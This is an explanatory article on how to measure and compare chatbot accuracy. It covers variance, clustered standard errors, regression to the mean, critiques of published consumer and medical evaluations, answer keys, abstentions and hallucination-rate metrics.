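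In a true-or-false test, for example, a model at temperature zero always gives the answer it assigns the higher probability. It will always get right a question that it used to get right 60% of the time, and always get wrong one that it used to get right 40% of the time. If the chances of a correct answer were spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions, this removes the run variance but triples the question variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run stays the same, but more runs can no longer reduce it.

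Temperature can also change the score. If the model's chances of answering each question correctly at the normal temperature are spread evenly from one-third to 100%, it gets 67% of answers right at that temperature and 75% at zero. A tester who used the lower setting would overestimate how often the model is right for people who use the normal one.

### Why more raters can't replace more questions

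It is easy to add raters by sending the same twenty answers to a few more colleagues. Suppose that raters' overall preferences between A and B have a standard deviation of 0.3 stars (a variance of 0.09) and that the other two variances stay the same.

| Questions | Raters | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.39 stars |
| 10 | 3 | 0.30 stars |
| 10 | 10 | 0.26 stars |
| 10 | unlimited | 0.25 stars |
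| 30 | 3 | 0.22 stars |

Three raters and thirty questions give a more precise result than any number of raters on ten questions. All the raters read the same answers, so if the questions happen to suit A, adding raters won't correct for that. Using more than one rater still matters, because with only one the standard error never falls below 0.30 stars, however many questions there are.

### Several questions about one subject

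The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If a variant has mixed up the facts of one war, it will probably get several questions about that war wrong, so the tester learns less from five such questions than from five about different subjects. Statisticians call a group of related questions like this a *cluster*.

Repeated runs of the same question also form a cluster. Someone who ran ten questions five times each and treated the results as fifty separate observations would calculate a standard error of about 0.11 stars, when it is actually 0.20. The simplest way to avoid this is to average the runs for each question, then calculate the standard error from the ten averages.

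For related questions, Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, a method from the social sciences:

clustered standard error² = ordinary standard error² + sum of products ÷ *n*²

The tester subtracts the overall average from each question's result, then multiplies the two differences for every pair of questions in the same cluster and counts each product twice. If results within a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The products roughly cancel out if the results are unrelated.

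In the invented fact-check, only B was right on questions 1, 3 and 7, and only A was right on question 4. Scoring these as +1 and −1, and the other six questions as 0, gives B an average lead of 0.20 with an ordinary standard error of 0.20. Now suppose that questions 1, 3 and 7 were all about the same war. Each is 0.8 above the average, so each of the three pairs has a product of 0.64, and counting them twice gives 3.84. The clustered standard error is:

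√(0.20² + 3.84 ÷ 100) = 0.28

B's lead is the same as before but less certain, because it now depends on one war.

Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic's models on three published benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 |
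| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 |

A standard error three times as large means the test is only as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent questions, so DROP's 9,622 questions give the precision of about 1,000 independent ones. The two reading tests differ a lot, partly because DROP has about sixteen questions per passage and RACE-H has three or four.

The software library by Chandrahas includes a bootstrap function for clustered data. It draws whole clusters, so that questions on one passage or repeated answers to one question stay together. This works well only with many clusters. Ten questions on three subjects form only three clusters, and Miller's formula is also unreliable with so few. A tester with time for only ten questions would do better to ask one question on each of ten subjects.

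### Asking the same questions every day

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Some questions were simple and factual, and others were about contested civic topics, such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. One of the five criteria was consistency, which meant giving materially the same answer over time and when the wording of the question changed.

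The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive topics. But some presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

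Daily repetition can catch errors that a single afternoon of testing would miss. But an answer can be wrong on Sunday and right on Monday for several reasons. The model may have picked different words by chance, its developer may have updated it, it may have found a better web page, or the correct answer may have changed if the question is about current policy. A long series of answers helps to separate these explanations, because chance errors should be scattered across the ten weeks, while an update is more likely to cause a lasting change. However, repeating the same 22 questions for ten weeks doesn't show how the models would do on other questions.

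### Right once or right every time

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a test that measures repeated success directly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 easy prompts in families of four, each with one original question and three close variants. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

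Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and counted how often each was right on a single try. They also counted the families of related prompts in which a model was right on every prompt in every run.

| Measure | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Right at least once in a family | 100% |
| Right every time in a family | 80.5% to 92.4% (average 85.8%) |

One of the weaker models was right every time in only 18.6% of families.

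None of the five best models failed every time on any family, so their errors depended on the run or the version of the question. If a model always failed the same 3% of families and never failed any other, its score for being right every time would be 97%, the same as on a single try. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would get four in a row right only 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time. Scores for repeated success should therefore be lower when errors are partly random. A tester who runs each question once can't tell whether a model that fails a question always fails it or only failed that time.

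*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Because the test has 136 families, the top score has a margin of error of four or five points in either direction, and small gaps near the top could easily be due to chance.

Rojas also concludes that the best model gets roughly one easy question in thirteen wrong. This is too pessimistic, because the 7.6% behind that figure is the share of families with at least one error. Kelly and colleagues also selected the original questions for difficulty, keeping a question only if at least one of five earlier models, such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it leaves out the easy questions that these models reliably get right.

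We can also learn little from the figures about short factual questions in text, since 73% of the wrong answers came from tasks that involved looking at images. But Kelly and colleagues took a precaution that would suit any test by publishing only about a fifth of the prompts, which makes it harder for developers to prepare their models for the rest.

### Asking again only where the model failed

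*Accuracy and Reliability of Chatbot Responses to Physician Questions* (Goodman, Patrinely and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on 284 medical questions in early 2023. Thirty-three physicians in 17 specialties wrote 180 of them, and two of the researchers wrote the rest. The question writers rated the answers from 1 (completely incorrect) to 6 (completely correct). Answers to the 33 physicians' 180 questions averaged 4.4, but 36 of them scored only 1 or 2.

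The researchers asked ChatGPT 34 of these 36 questions again, 8 to 17 days after the first attempt. The median rating rose from 2 to 4 and the average from 1.6 to 3.9. Ratings rose for 26 answers, stayed the same for seven and fell for one. One question was about how long a patient should take two anti-clotting drugs after a certain kind of stroke. On 9 January, ChatGPT answered at least a year and scored 1. On 20 January, it answered at least 90 days, with longer treatment for some patients, and scored 6.

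Goodman and colleagues describe this as a significant improvement over a short time, and suggest that model updates and user feedback could explain it. But ratings chosen for being low tend to rise on a second attempt even if the model hasn't changed, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly every time someone asks, and it gets 30 wrong in the first round. If the tester repeats only those 30, the model will get about 21 of them right, so its score on them will rise from 0% to about 70% even though the model has not improved. If the tester also repeated the 70 questions the model got right, it would get about 21 of those wrong, and its total would still be about 70 out of 100.

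Real questions differ in difficulty, so a bad first answer is partly bad luck and partly a sign of a hard question. The expected second rating, if nothing has changed, is roughly:

overall average + *r* × (first rating − overall average)

Here *r* is the correlation between the ratings from two runs of the same questions. A low rating stays low if *r* is 1, but if *r* is 0, the first rating was pure luck and the expected second rating is the average. For the physicians' questions, an *r* of 0.5 would give an expected second rating of 4.4 − 0.5 × 2.8 = 3.0, which would explain more than half of the rise. To explain all of it, *r* would have to be about 0.18, which would mean ChatGPT's ratings were mostly luck.

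So the model may well have improved, but by less than the figures suggest. The correlation is unknown because the researchers repeated only the questions with bad answers. If they had also repeated some of the 71 questions that had scored 6, many lower ratings would have been evidence of chance. Ratings were also more likely to rise because an answer rated 1 can't be rated lower.

The same study includes a fairer comparison. Two physicians had rated answers to 44 questions about melanoma and immunotherapy, and 90 days later they rated answers that GPT-4, a newer model, gave to the same 44 questions. The average rating rose from 5.2 to 5.7. Regression to the mean doesn't explain this rise, because the researchers repeated every question, whatever its first rating. But this comparison is between two models, so it doesn't show whether the older one improved within two weeks.

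A developer can make the same mistake with the invented comparison. Suppose they rewrite A's system prompt and test it on only the four questions that A got wrong. If A has a 60% chance of being right on any question and the new prompt changes nothing, A will probably still get two or three of the four right. Testing the new prompt on all ten questions would show whether A now gets some of the other six wrong.

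Regression to the mean also affects the winner of a ranking. If six identical variants each answer ten questions, with the same spread of ratings as in the earlier example, the top one will score about 0.36 stars above its true average. In a second test with new questions, it will on average lose all of that advantage.

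## What do published comparisons of this kind support?

To judge a published comparison, it helps to ask what the raters scored, whether the models answered enough questions to support the ranking, and whether people still use those models. It makes sense to judge the ranking and the individual findings separately, because one part of a result can be sound when the rest isn't.

### Forty questions and six tools

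In September 2025, Which? asked six AI tools 40 common questions about money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. Experts, including staff from its money and legal helplines, marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility (for example, whether health advice came with a prominent warning to consult a doctor). Which? combined the marks into a score out of 100.

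| Tool | Score | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71 | 40 |
| Google AI Overviews | 70 | 28 |
| Gemini | 69 | 40 |
| Copilot | 68 | 40 |
| ChatGPT | 64 | 40 |
| Meta AI | 55 | 40 |

The score measures a mixture of qualities, but readers can easily mistake it for a measure of accuracy. MLex's news summary *Meta AI, ChatGPT among AI chatbots giving risky advice* (2025) called it a "reliability score".

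Which? published the scores without their spread, so we have to assume one to judge the ranking. If the marks for individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference between two tools with 40 answers each is:

20 × √(1/40 + 1/40) = 4.5 points

The 95% interval then extends about 9 points either side of the measured difference.

| Comparison | Lead | 95% interval |
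|---|---|---|
| Perplexity over Copilot | 3 points | −6 to 12 |
| Perplexity over ChatGPT | 7 points | −2 to 16 |
| ChatGPT over Meta AI | 9 points | 0 to 18 |
| Copilot over Meta AI | 13 points | 4 to 22 |

The top four tools can't be ranked. On 40 questions, the highest and lowest scores of four equally good tools would differ by 6.5 points on average by chance, and these four differ by only 3. Meta AI's last place is much better supported. Each of the top four beat it by a margin that remains significant after Holm's correction for 15 pairwise comparisons, although ChatGPT's margin is borderline.

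A paired comparison would be more sensitive, since the tools answered the same questions. If the differences between two tools' marks also have a standard deviation of 20, the interval narrows to about 6 points either side. ChatGPT's lead over Meta AI is then clear, but Perplexity's lead over Copilot would be significant only if the standard deviation of the differences were below about 10 points. With a standard deviation of 20, a test would need about 350 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points.

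AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, came second but appeared for only 28 of the 40 questions. Which? adjusted the score proportionally and called it comparable, but this doesn't correct for any difference in difficulty between those 28 questions and the other 12. If AI Overviews had scored 60 on the other 12, its average would have been 67 and it would have come fourth. A fairer ranking would compare all six tools on the 28 questions they all answered.

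Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that AI Overviews did better than Gemini on law and health, while Gemini did better on money and consumer rights. With an average of seven AI Overviews answers per topic, those differences could easily be due to chance.

The errors that Which? documented don't depend on the scores. One question asked how to invest an annual ISA allowance of £25,000, a deliberate mistake because the limit for these tax-free British savings accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules. Gemini, Perplexity and Meta AI corrected it, so the tool in last place caught an error that a tool that scored 13 points higher missed. ChatGPT also said travel insurance was mandatory for visits to Schengen countries, which isn't true for British residents because they don't need a visa. Gemini advised withholding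 money from a builder after a bad job, which Which? warned could put the customer in breach of contract.

Which? concluded that the tools made too many errors and that some of the most popular were among the least reliable. The examples support the first conclusion. The second is less certain for ChatGPT, the most used tool in Which?'s survey, because it was only 4 points behind Copilot. The ranking is also out of date. OpenAI described GPT-5 as its latest default model when it replied to this test, but listed GPT-5.5 among its latest models when it replied to a later Which? test.

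### What a combined score hides

In the later test with 15 personal finance questions, Which? marked the free versions of five tools on similar criteria, with up to 20 marks for each. This time it published the results for every criterion.

| Share of marks | Gemini | Copilot | AI Overviews | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67% | 66% | 61% | 58% | 58% |
| Honesty | 69% | 69% | 69% | 65% | 69% |
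| Relevance and usefulness | 67% | 66% | 64% | 58% | 56% |
| Clarity and context | 70% | 71% | 63% | 66% | 68% |
| Ethical responsibility | 69% | 60% | 60% | 54% | 47% |
| **Overall** | 68% | 66% | 63% | 60% | 60% |

Under this scheme, an answer with no marks for accuracy can still get 80 out of 100, while a completely accurate answer with 12 marks on each of the other criteria gets 68. An expert who noticed that an answer was false would probably also mark it down for usefulness, so a score of 80 is unlikely unless the expert misses the error.

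The models rank in the same order for accuracy as they do overall, but the combined score doesn't show the reasons for that order. Gemini leads Perplexity by about 9 points overall. Half of that lead comes from ethical responsibility and only a fifth from accuracy. Without the marks for ethical responsibility, Gemini's lead over Copilot would shrink from 2 points to a quarter of a point.

Fifteen questions are too few to rank tools with much confidence. If the per-question differences between two tools' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference extends about 11 points either side, which is more than the gap between first and last place.

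Google objected that 15 queries were "not a representative sample size". This is a fair criticism of the ranking, but representativeness and size are separate matters. Which? chose popular questions, so the sample is more representative of what people ask, though still small. The objection also doesn't account for the errors. ChatGPT invented a savings product and recommended the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. Copilot and AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024.

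OpenAI said it got different results with ChatGPT's search tool switched on. Josh Wilson, who ran the test, told Rowe in *Can AI replace financial advice?* that the results were "just a snapshot", but that anybody could get the same bad answers. He added that even if only one user in 10 or 20 did, the potential for harm would be enormous. His concern is reasonable, but the test doesn't show how often each error occurs. Even if 1% of answers contained a serious error, an organisation that reviewed 228 answers, as Which? did in 2025, would expect to find two or three with one.

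The rankings also changed considerably between the two tests. Perplexity came first in 2025, with the highest marks for accuracy, and joint last in the later test, with the joint lowest. For the five tools in both tests, the two rankings are practically unrelated (a rank correlation of −0.1). The developers had updated their tools in the meantime, and the questions and criteria differed, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to chance. Still, someone who chose Perplexity because it came first in 2025 had little reason to expect it to do well on the finance questions.

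### Ten questions and eight surgeons

Medical researchers often publish more detail. Vivekanantha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the performance of five large language models*, asked five chatbots ten questions about unstable kneecaps in August 2024. Eight surgeons, who knew which chatbot had written each answer, rated the answers on a four-point scale on which 1 is best:

- 1: factual and free of inaccuracies
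- 2: correct but missing some finer points
- 3: outdated or irrelevant
- 4: incorrect, or so general that it could mislead or do harm

The study calls this an accuracy score, but the scale also covers completeness and relevance.

| Chatbot | Average rating | Ratings of 1 (of 80) | Ratings of 4 (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1.79 | 38 | 5 |
| Claude 2 | 1.84 | 38 | 1 |
| Perplexity | 1.86 | 33 | 3 |
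| Copilot | 2.00 | 26 | 3 |
| Gemini | 2.46 | 22 | 17 |

A Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares several groups by the order of their ratings, found a significant difference between the chatbots (p = 0.0005). In follow-up tests, the other four chatbots each scored significantly higher than Gemini, with p-values from 0.00002 to 0.01, but did not differ significantly from one another.

Vivekanantha and colleagues published all 400 ratings, so readers can check the result with a paired test. Gemini's average rating was worse than ChatGPT's on all ten questions (p = 0.002 in a sign test). It was worse than Claude's and Copilot's on nine and tied with each on one (p = 0.004), and worse than Perplexity's on nine of ten (p = 0.021). Ten questions were enough to show that this panel preferred the other chatbots' answers to Gemini's.

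We can be less sure that other surgeons would agree. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the surgeons' agreement with each other was between 0.44 and 0.46 for four of the chatbots and −0.04 for Gemini. Of the eight surgeons, five gave Gemini the worst average of the five chatbots, one gave it the best, and another ranked it second. The eighth gave all 50 answers the top mark, so those ratings don't distinguish between the chatbots. Gemini's average was 0.59 points worse than that of the other four, and treating the surgeons as a sample gives a 95% interval from 0.06 points better to 1.24 worse. The surgeons could also see the chatbots' names, so their opinions of the chatbots may have influenced their ratings.

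One question was about when patients who don't have surgery should start range-of-motion exercises. One surgeon gave all five answers a 4, while three others gave all five a 1. The ratings don't show who was right. The questions came from a published consensus of 60 surgeons, so comparing the answers with that text might have resolved the disagreement.

Vivekanantha and colleagues acknowledge the lack of blinding, the small number of questions and the frequent updates to the models. They still encourage patients to use the four better chatbots, even though each received at least one rating of 4. The finding about Gemini applies to a version that was 15 months old when the study appeared.

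### Similarity to an expert text

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Acute-on-Chronic Pancreatitis*, Pistrițu, Pahomeanu and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots ten questions from an expert position statement on a disease of the pancreas. Thirteen doctors, who didn't know which chatbot had written which answer, rated each answer's similarity to the statement from 1 ("no similarity") to 5 ("identical").

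| Chatbot | Average length | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 312 words | 3.79 |
| ChatGPT | 295 words | 3.69 |
| Gemini | 176 words | 3.45 |
| Copilot | 127 words | 3.31 |
| Brave Leo | 84 words | 2.98 |
| Alice | 45 words | 2.44 |

Ranking by rating gives the same order as ranking by answer length, and the correlation between the two is 0.92. Long answers may have impressed the doctors, as they did crowdworkers in earlier experiments. But a 45-word answer can't cover many of the points in an expert statement, so the longer answers may really have been more similar to it. Six averages aren't enough to separate these explanations. Comparing long and short answers from the same chatbot would be a better test.

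Under either explanation, the rating doesn't measure accuracy. Adding a true statement that isn't in the reference text makes an answer less similar to that text, and a long answer can match most of the text and still contain a dangerous error. Pistrițu and colleagues say that the ratings reflect perceived similarity and not "direct factual verification".

The doctors' high agreement score, 0.96 out of 1, describes the average of all 13 doctors' ratings. It implies a reliability of only about 0.65 for a single doctor. The significance tests overstate the certainty of the results because they treat the 780 ratings as separate observations, although each chatbot gave only ten answers. Claude's 0.34-star lead over Gemini was significant in those tests. If the answers varied as much from question to question and run to run as in the earlier invented example, the standard error from the ten questions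 alone would be 0.25 stars, and the lead would no longer be clear.

Alice's last place is also doubtful because Alice is a Russian chatbot, and the researchers used Google Translate to put the questions into Russian and the answers back into English. They acknowledge that this may have made Alice look worse than it was.

The study appeared in August 2026, but it tested GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all from 2024 or earlier. Pistrițu and colleagues call it exploratory and warn that the results may not apply to newer versions. The link between length and ratings is probably its most useful finding for someone planning a new comparison.

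### When nearly every answer gets a high rating

*Systematic Review on Large Language Models in Orthopaedic Surgery* (Mo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 studies, all of which included ChatGPT. Among those that assessed answers to patients' questions, grading by physicians was the most common method, used in 17 studies. On five-point scales, ChatGPT's average scores ranged from 3.87 to 4.9.

On exam questions with known answers, GPT-4 got between 47% and 74% right, while trainee surgeons got about 75%. Exam questions are probably harder than patients' questions, so this doesn't prove the raters were lenient. But an average of 4.9 stars doesn't mean a model gets nearly everything in the field right.

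Such high ratings also leave little room for differences. In *Assessing the Validity, Safety, and Utility of ChatGPT’s Responses*, rehabilitation doctors rated 14 answers about frozen shoulder on three qualities, and 11 of the answers got full marks on all three. A better model could hardly have scored higher. *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026) reports this *ceiling effect* in a comparison of models for online counselling. Raters called 73% of each model's answers "Good" for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, so the categories couldn't separate the two. Ranking the answers within each category helped to distinguish tied models. Among the lower-rated models, whose share of good answers ranged from 39% to 5%, the categories alone worked well enough.

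When almost every answer gets the same rating, agreement between raters is also hard to interpret, because two people who gave nearly every answer that rating without reading it would agree almost every time. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, two raters gave the same score to 98.2% of 110 answers on scales for clinical quality and risk, but their agreement beyond chance was only 0.49, with an interval from about 0 to 1.

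Even real agreement between raters doesn't show that they are right, as *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots* points out. That study of mouth ulcer advice found 16 potentially unsafe answers among 150 and no significant difference between five chatbots. It correctly notes that the lack of a significant difference doesn't mean the five are equally safe.

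The choice of questions can push ratings up too. Ramadanov, Penchev and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT provides accurate and safe responses to patient questions on hip arthroscopy*, combined eight studies with 10 to 30 questions each and estimated that 88.6% of answers were accurate. They judged all eight to be at high risk of bias because of how the researchers chose the questions. ChatGPT wrote the questions in two of the studies, and the raters accepted all 45 of its answers as accurate. Raters judged all 20 of GPT-4o's answers accurate in one study, but only 19 of 30 in another. The model was the same, so the gap must come largely from the questions, the raters or chance. The title's claim that the answers are "accurate and safe" is too strong for this evidence.

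A good average can also hide a single bad answer. In *ChatGPT delivers mostly satisfactory but occasionally inaccurate and potentially unsafe answers*, eight raters scored answers to 15 questions that a surgeon might ask, using the same four-point scale as the kneecap study. The average was 2.1, close to "satisfactory". But the answer about how to position the patient averaged 4.0, so all eight raters gave it the worst possible mark. This rating is stronger evidence than the average because it doesn't depend on which other questions were chosen.

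### A ranking of nearly sixty models

In 2023, *LLMFAO* ranked language models by having people choose between two answers. Its subtitle promises sixty models and a dozen prompts, and the final data covered 58 models and 13 prompts. For each model and prompt, the author picked the three answers from other models that differed most in wording. This gave 2,139 pairs, each judged by five people. A *Bradley–Terry model* then turned the choices into a strength for each language model. In this kind of model, the probability that people prefer X to Y is:

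strength of X ÷ (strength of X + strength of Y)

The author also listed the prompts that each of the top seven models had failed.

| Place | Model | Strength | Prompts failed (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 | 0.0410 | 1 |
| 2 | Platypus-2 Instruct | 0.0292 | 2 |
| 3 | Cohere's command | 0.0288 | 5 |
| 4 | ReMM SLERP | 0.0272 | 5 |
| 5 | LLaMA-2-Chat | 0.0264 | 2 |
| 6 | Claude v1 | 0.0263 | 1 |
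| 7 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.0259 | 3 |

The third-placed model failed five prompts, while Claude v1 failed only one and came sixth. By the formula, people would prefer the third-placed model's answer to Claude's only 52% of the time, so their order means little. They would prefer GPT-4's answer to the second-placed model's 58% of the time. The author fairly described GPT-4's lead as large and the gaps behind it as small.

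But 58 models form 1,653 possible pairs, so there were only about 1.3 comparisons per pair on average, unevenly distributed. The author warned that a weak model might have met only other weak models and suggested adding pairs to connect them. None of the seven is a current model, but the mismatch between preferences and failed prompts still illustrates why the two need separate scores.

### Results about older models

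Recent publications can test older models. *An Assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.0 Responses to Scoliosis FAQs*, from April 2026, compares two models that were about three years old by then. Its raters also knew which model had written each answer.

Readers often can't tell which model the researchers tested. Huo, Boyle and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, reviewed 137 studies and found only one that fully described the model version. The model behind "ChatGPT" changes, so nobody can match a score to a model without a version and a date. Huo and colleagues also found that 64.5% of the studies used subjective judgement to decide what counted as a good answer. Full Fact, by contrast, published the questions and benchmark answers for its daily test.

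Published questions and documented errors can remain useful after the ranking is out of date, because anyone can ask a current model the same questions. The correct answers may need updating first, for example if a tax rate has changed.

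## How can the same hours of work measure accuracy better?

A tester who wants to know which variant is more accurate can look up the right answers beforehand and mark each reply against them. If the questions are short, this takes no longer than giving careful star ratings.

### Writing the answer key

An *answer key* lists the correct answer to each question and its source. The tester should write it before reading any replies, because someone who has just read a confident answer can easily end up searching for a source that agrees with it. The key should also record the date and how exact an answer has to be. For the length of Jupiter's day, a tester might accept both "about ten hours" and "9 hours and 55 minutes".

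Looking for sources also exposes bad questions. In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) built a test of how often language models make up facts in Arabic. They started with 1,500 questions and kept 1,153 after removing duplicates and any that were ambiguous, asked for an opinion, had no reliable source or had reliable sources that disagreed. They dropped law as a topic because the right answer often depends on the country.

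More specific wording can often fix a vague question. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a 6,000-question benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose software narrowed this question to a case that the Privy Council decided in 2020.

Some questions are deliberately misleading, such as one in HalluScore that asks when Saudi Arabia gained independence from colonial rule. For these, the answer key should give rejecting the false premise as the correct response. "I don't know" counts as an abstention rather than a correct answer.

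Answer keys also contain mistakes. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its benchmark in October, it revised questions that had turned out to be ambiguous or wrong. If both variants give the same answer and it differs from the key, the tester should check the source again and, if the key is wrong, rescore both variants.

### Marking the answers

Each reply then gets one of a few marks. Jackson and colleagues use four marks and illustrate them with a question about the heating value of coke made from coal, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8.

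| Reply | Mark |
|---|---|
| 24.8 | correct |
| 25 | partly correct |
| 28.0 | incorrect |
| "I'm not certain of the exact value" | not attempted |

A small test is simpler without the "partly correct" mark if the key specifies whether 25 is close enough. The marker still shouldn't know which variant wrote which answer, for the same reasons as with stars.

Written rules can stop the quality of the prose from affecting the mark. Under the HalluScore guidelines, a reply that isn't fluent passes if it contains the correct answer, so "Shortest day it is of Jupiter planet" would count as correct. A reply that misreads the question fails, as the true sentence about Mercury's year would. A tester can mark that sentence as incorrect and add the note "off-topic" to separate it from false statements.

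If the main answer is right but the reply adds a false detail, it passes and the marker copies out the false part. This matters when one variant writes more than the other. Claude Opus 4 averaged 25 words per answer and added false details to about 3% of its answers, while GPT-5 averaged 8 words and did so in about 1%. (The paper prints these figures as 0.03% and 0.01%, which would be less than one answer out of 827.)

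The HalluScore rules measure how often a model hallucinates, so a tester shouldn't copy them unchanged to measure accuracy. They give "I don't know" the same label as a correct answer, so a variant that gave this response to every question would have a perfect record. They also count a wrong answer presented as uncertain as an ordinary error rather than a hallucination. The tester has to count correct answers and abstentions separately.

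### Why abstentions need their own column

If only right answers count, a variant that guesses will outscore one that knows just as much but admits what it doesn't know, because a guess has some chance of being right.

Artificial Analysis therefore publishes several figures for each model. The *net score* is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the *hallucination rate* as:

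incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

This formula leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 50% means that when the model failed to give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one half the time, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

Leading models differed widely on this measure in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates for OpenAI's next models of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

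For four models, the published figures are enough to work out how the answers divide.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partly correct or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |

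A test that counted only correct answers would rank Opus above Carbon, by 65% to 58%, even though Opus gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score gives right and wrong answers equal weight, which puts Carbon ahead. Opus would lead only if a wrong answer counted less than about 0.6 times as much as a right one. That weighting might be reasonable for someone who checks every answer anyway, but not for someone asking about drug doses.

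The hallucination rate is also misleading on its own. Fable has the highest rate in the table but gave fewer wrong answers than Opus because it answered more questions correctly. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. A model that can answer very few questions correctly can still have a low rate if it usually declines to answer the rest.

The same thing can happen in a small test. Suppose A had replied "I don't know" to two of the four questions it got wrong in the invented comparison. A would have six right answers, two wrong answers and two abstentions, and a hallucination rate of 50%. B, with eight right and two wrong, would have a rate of 100%, even though it gave the same number of wrong answers as A and two more right ones. A tester should report all three counts and let readers decide how to weigh them.

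Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model refusing every question would get a net score of zero. In November 2025, that would have put it fourth out of 36 models, because only three scored above zero.

The instructions also affect how often a model abstains. Artificial Analysis tests models without access to the web or other tools, and tells each one to answer only if it is confident because not answering is better than being wrong. The same models may guess more often in an ordinary chat without these instructions. A tester should give both variants the same instructions, and use the ones they will have in practice.

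### Long answers, one claim at a time

A single mark is too crude for an answer of several paragraphs, which may contain thirty true statements and four false ones. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) popularised splitting such an answer into single claims and checking each one. Its example sentence, about the footballer Thierry Henry, contains five claims: his date of birth, that he is French, and that he is a professional football coach, a pundit and a former player.

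The score has two steps:

score of an answer = supported claims ÷ all claims

score of a variant = average score of the answers it gave

"Supported" means that a chosen source, in this case Wikipedia, backs the claim. The average leaves out questions that the model declined to answer.

Suppose a variant answers the question about the shortest day with "Jupiter has the shortest day of any planet, about ten hours. It is the largest planet and the fourth from the Sun, and Galileo discovered it in 1610."

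| Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| Jupiter has the shortest day of any planet | yes |
| Its day lasts about ten hours | yes |
| It is the largest planet | yes |
| It is the fourth planet from the Sun | no, the fifth |
| Galileo discovered it in 1610 | no, he discovered four of its moons |

The reply scores 3 ÷ 5 = 60%, although it answers the question correctly. If the variant's only other reply consists of one true claim, the variant's overall score is (60% + 100%) ÷ 2 = 80%. Pooling the claims would give 4 ÷ 6 = 67%, because the longer reply would count for more.

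Min and colleagues had people check 505 biographies written by three systems of the time. The original ChatGPT scored 58%, and an early version of Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71%. These scores are now only of historical interest. Claims near the end of a biography were also wrong more often than those near the beginning, so a tester who checks only the first paragraph will probably overestimate accuracy.

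With this method, a variant can score 100% by writing one safe sentence or by answering only the easy questions, so Min and colleagues recommend reporting the average number of claims as well. The method gives all claims equal weight, so a wrong dose lowers the score no more than a wrong birthplace.

Checking is slow too. Three biographies with about a hundred claims in total took about 25 minutes to check, even though other people had already split the text into claims. At that speed, six hours would be enough to check about 20 answers from each of two variants. Those answers might contain well over a thousand claims, but claims within the same answer are not independent.

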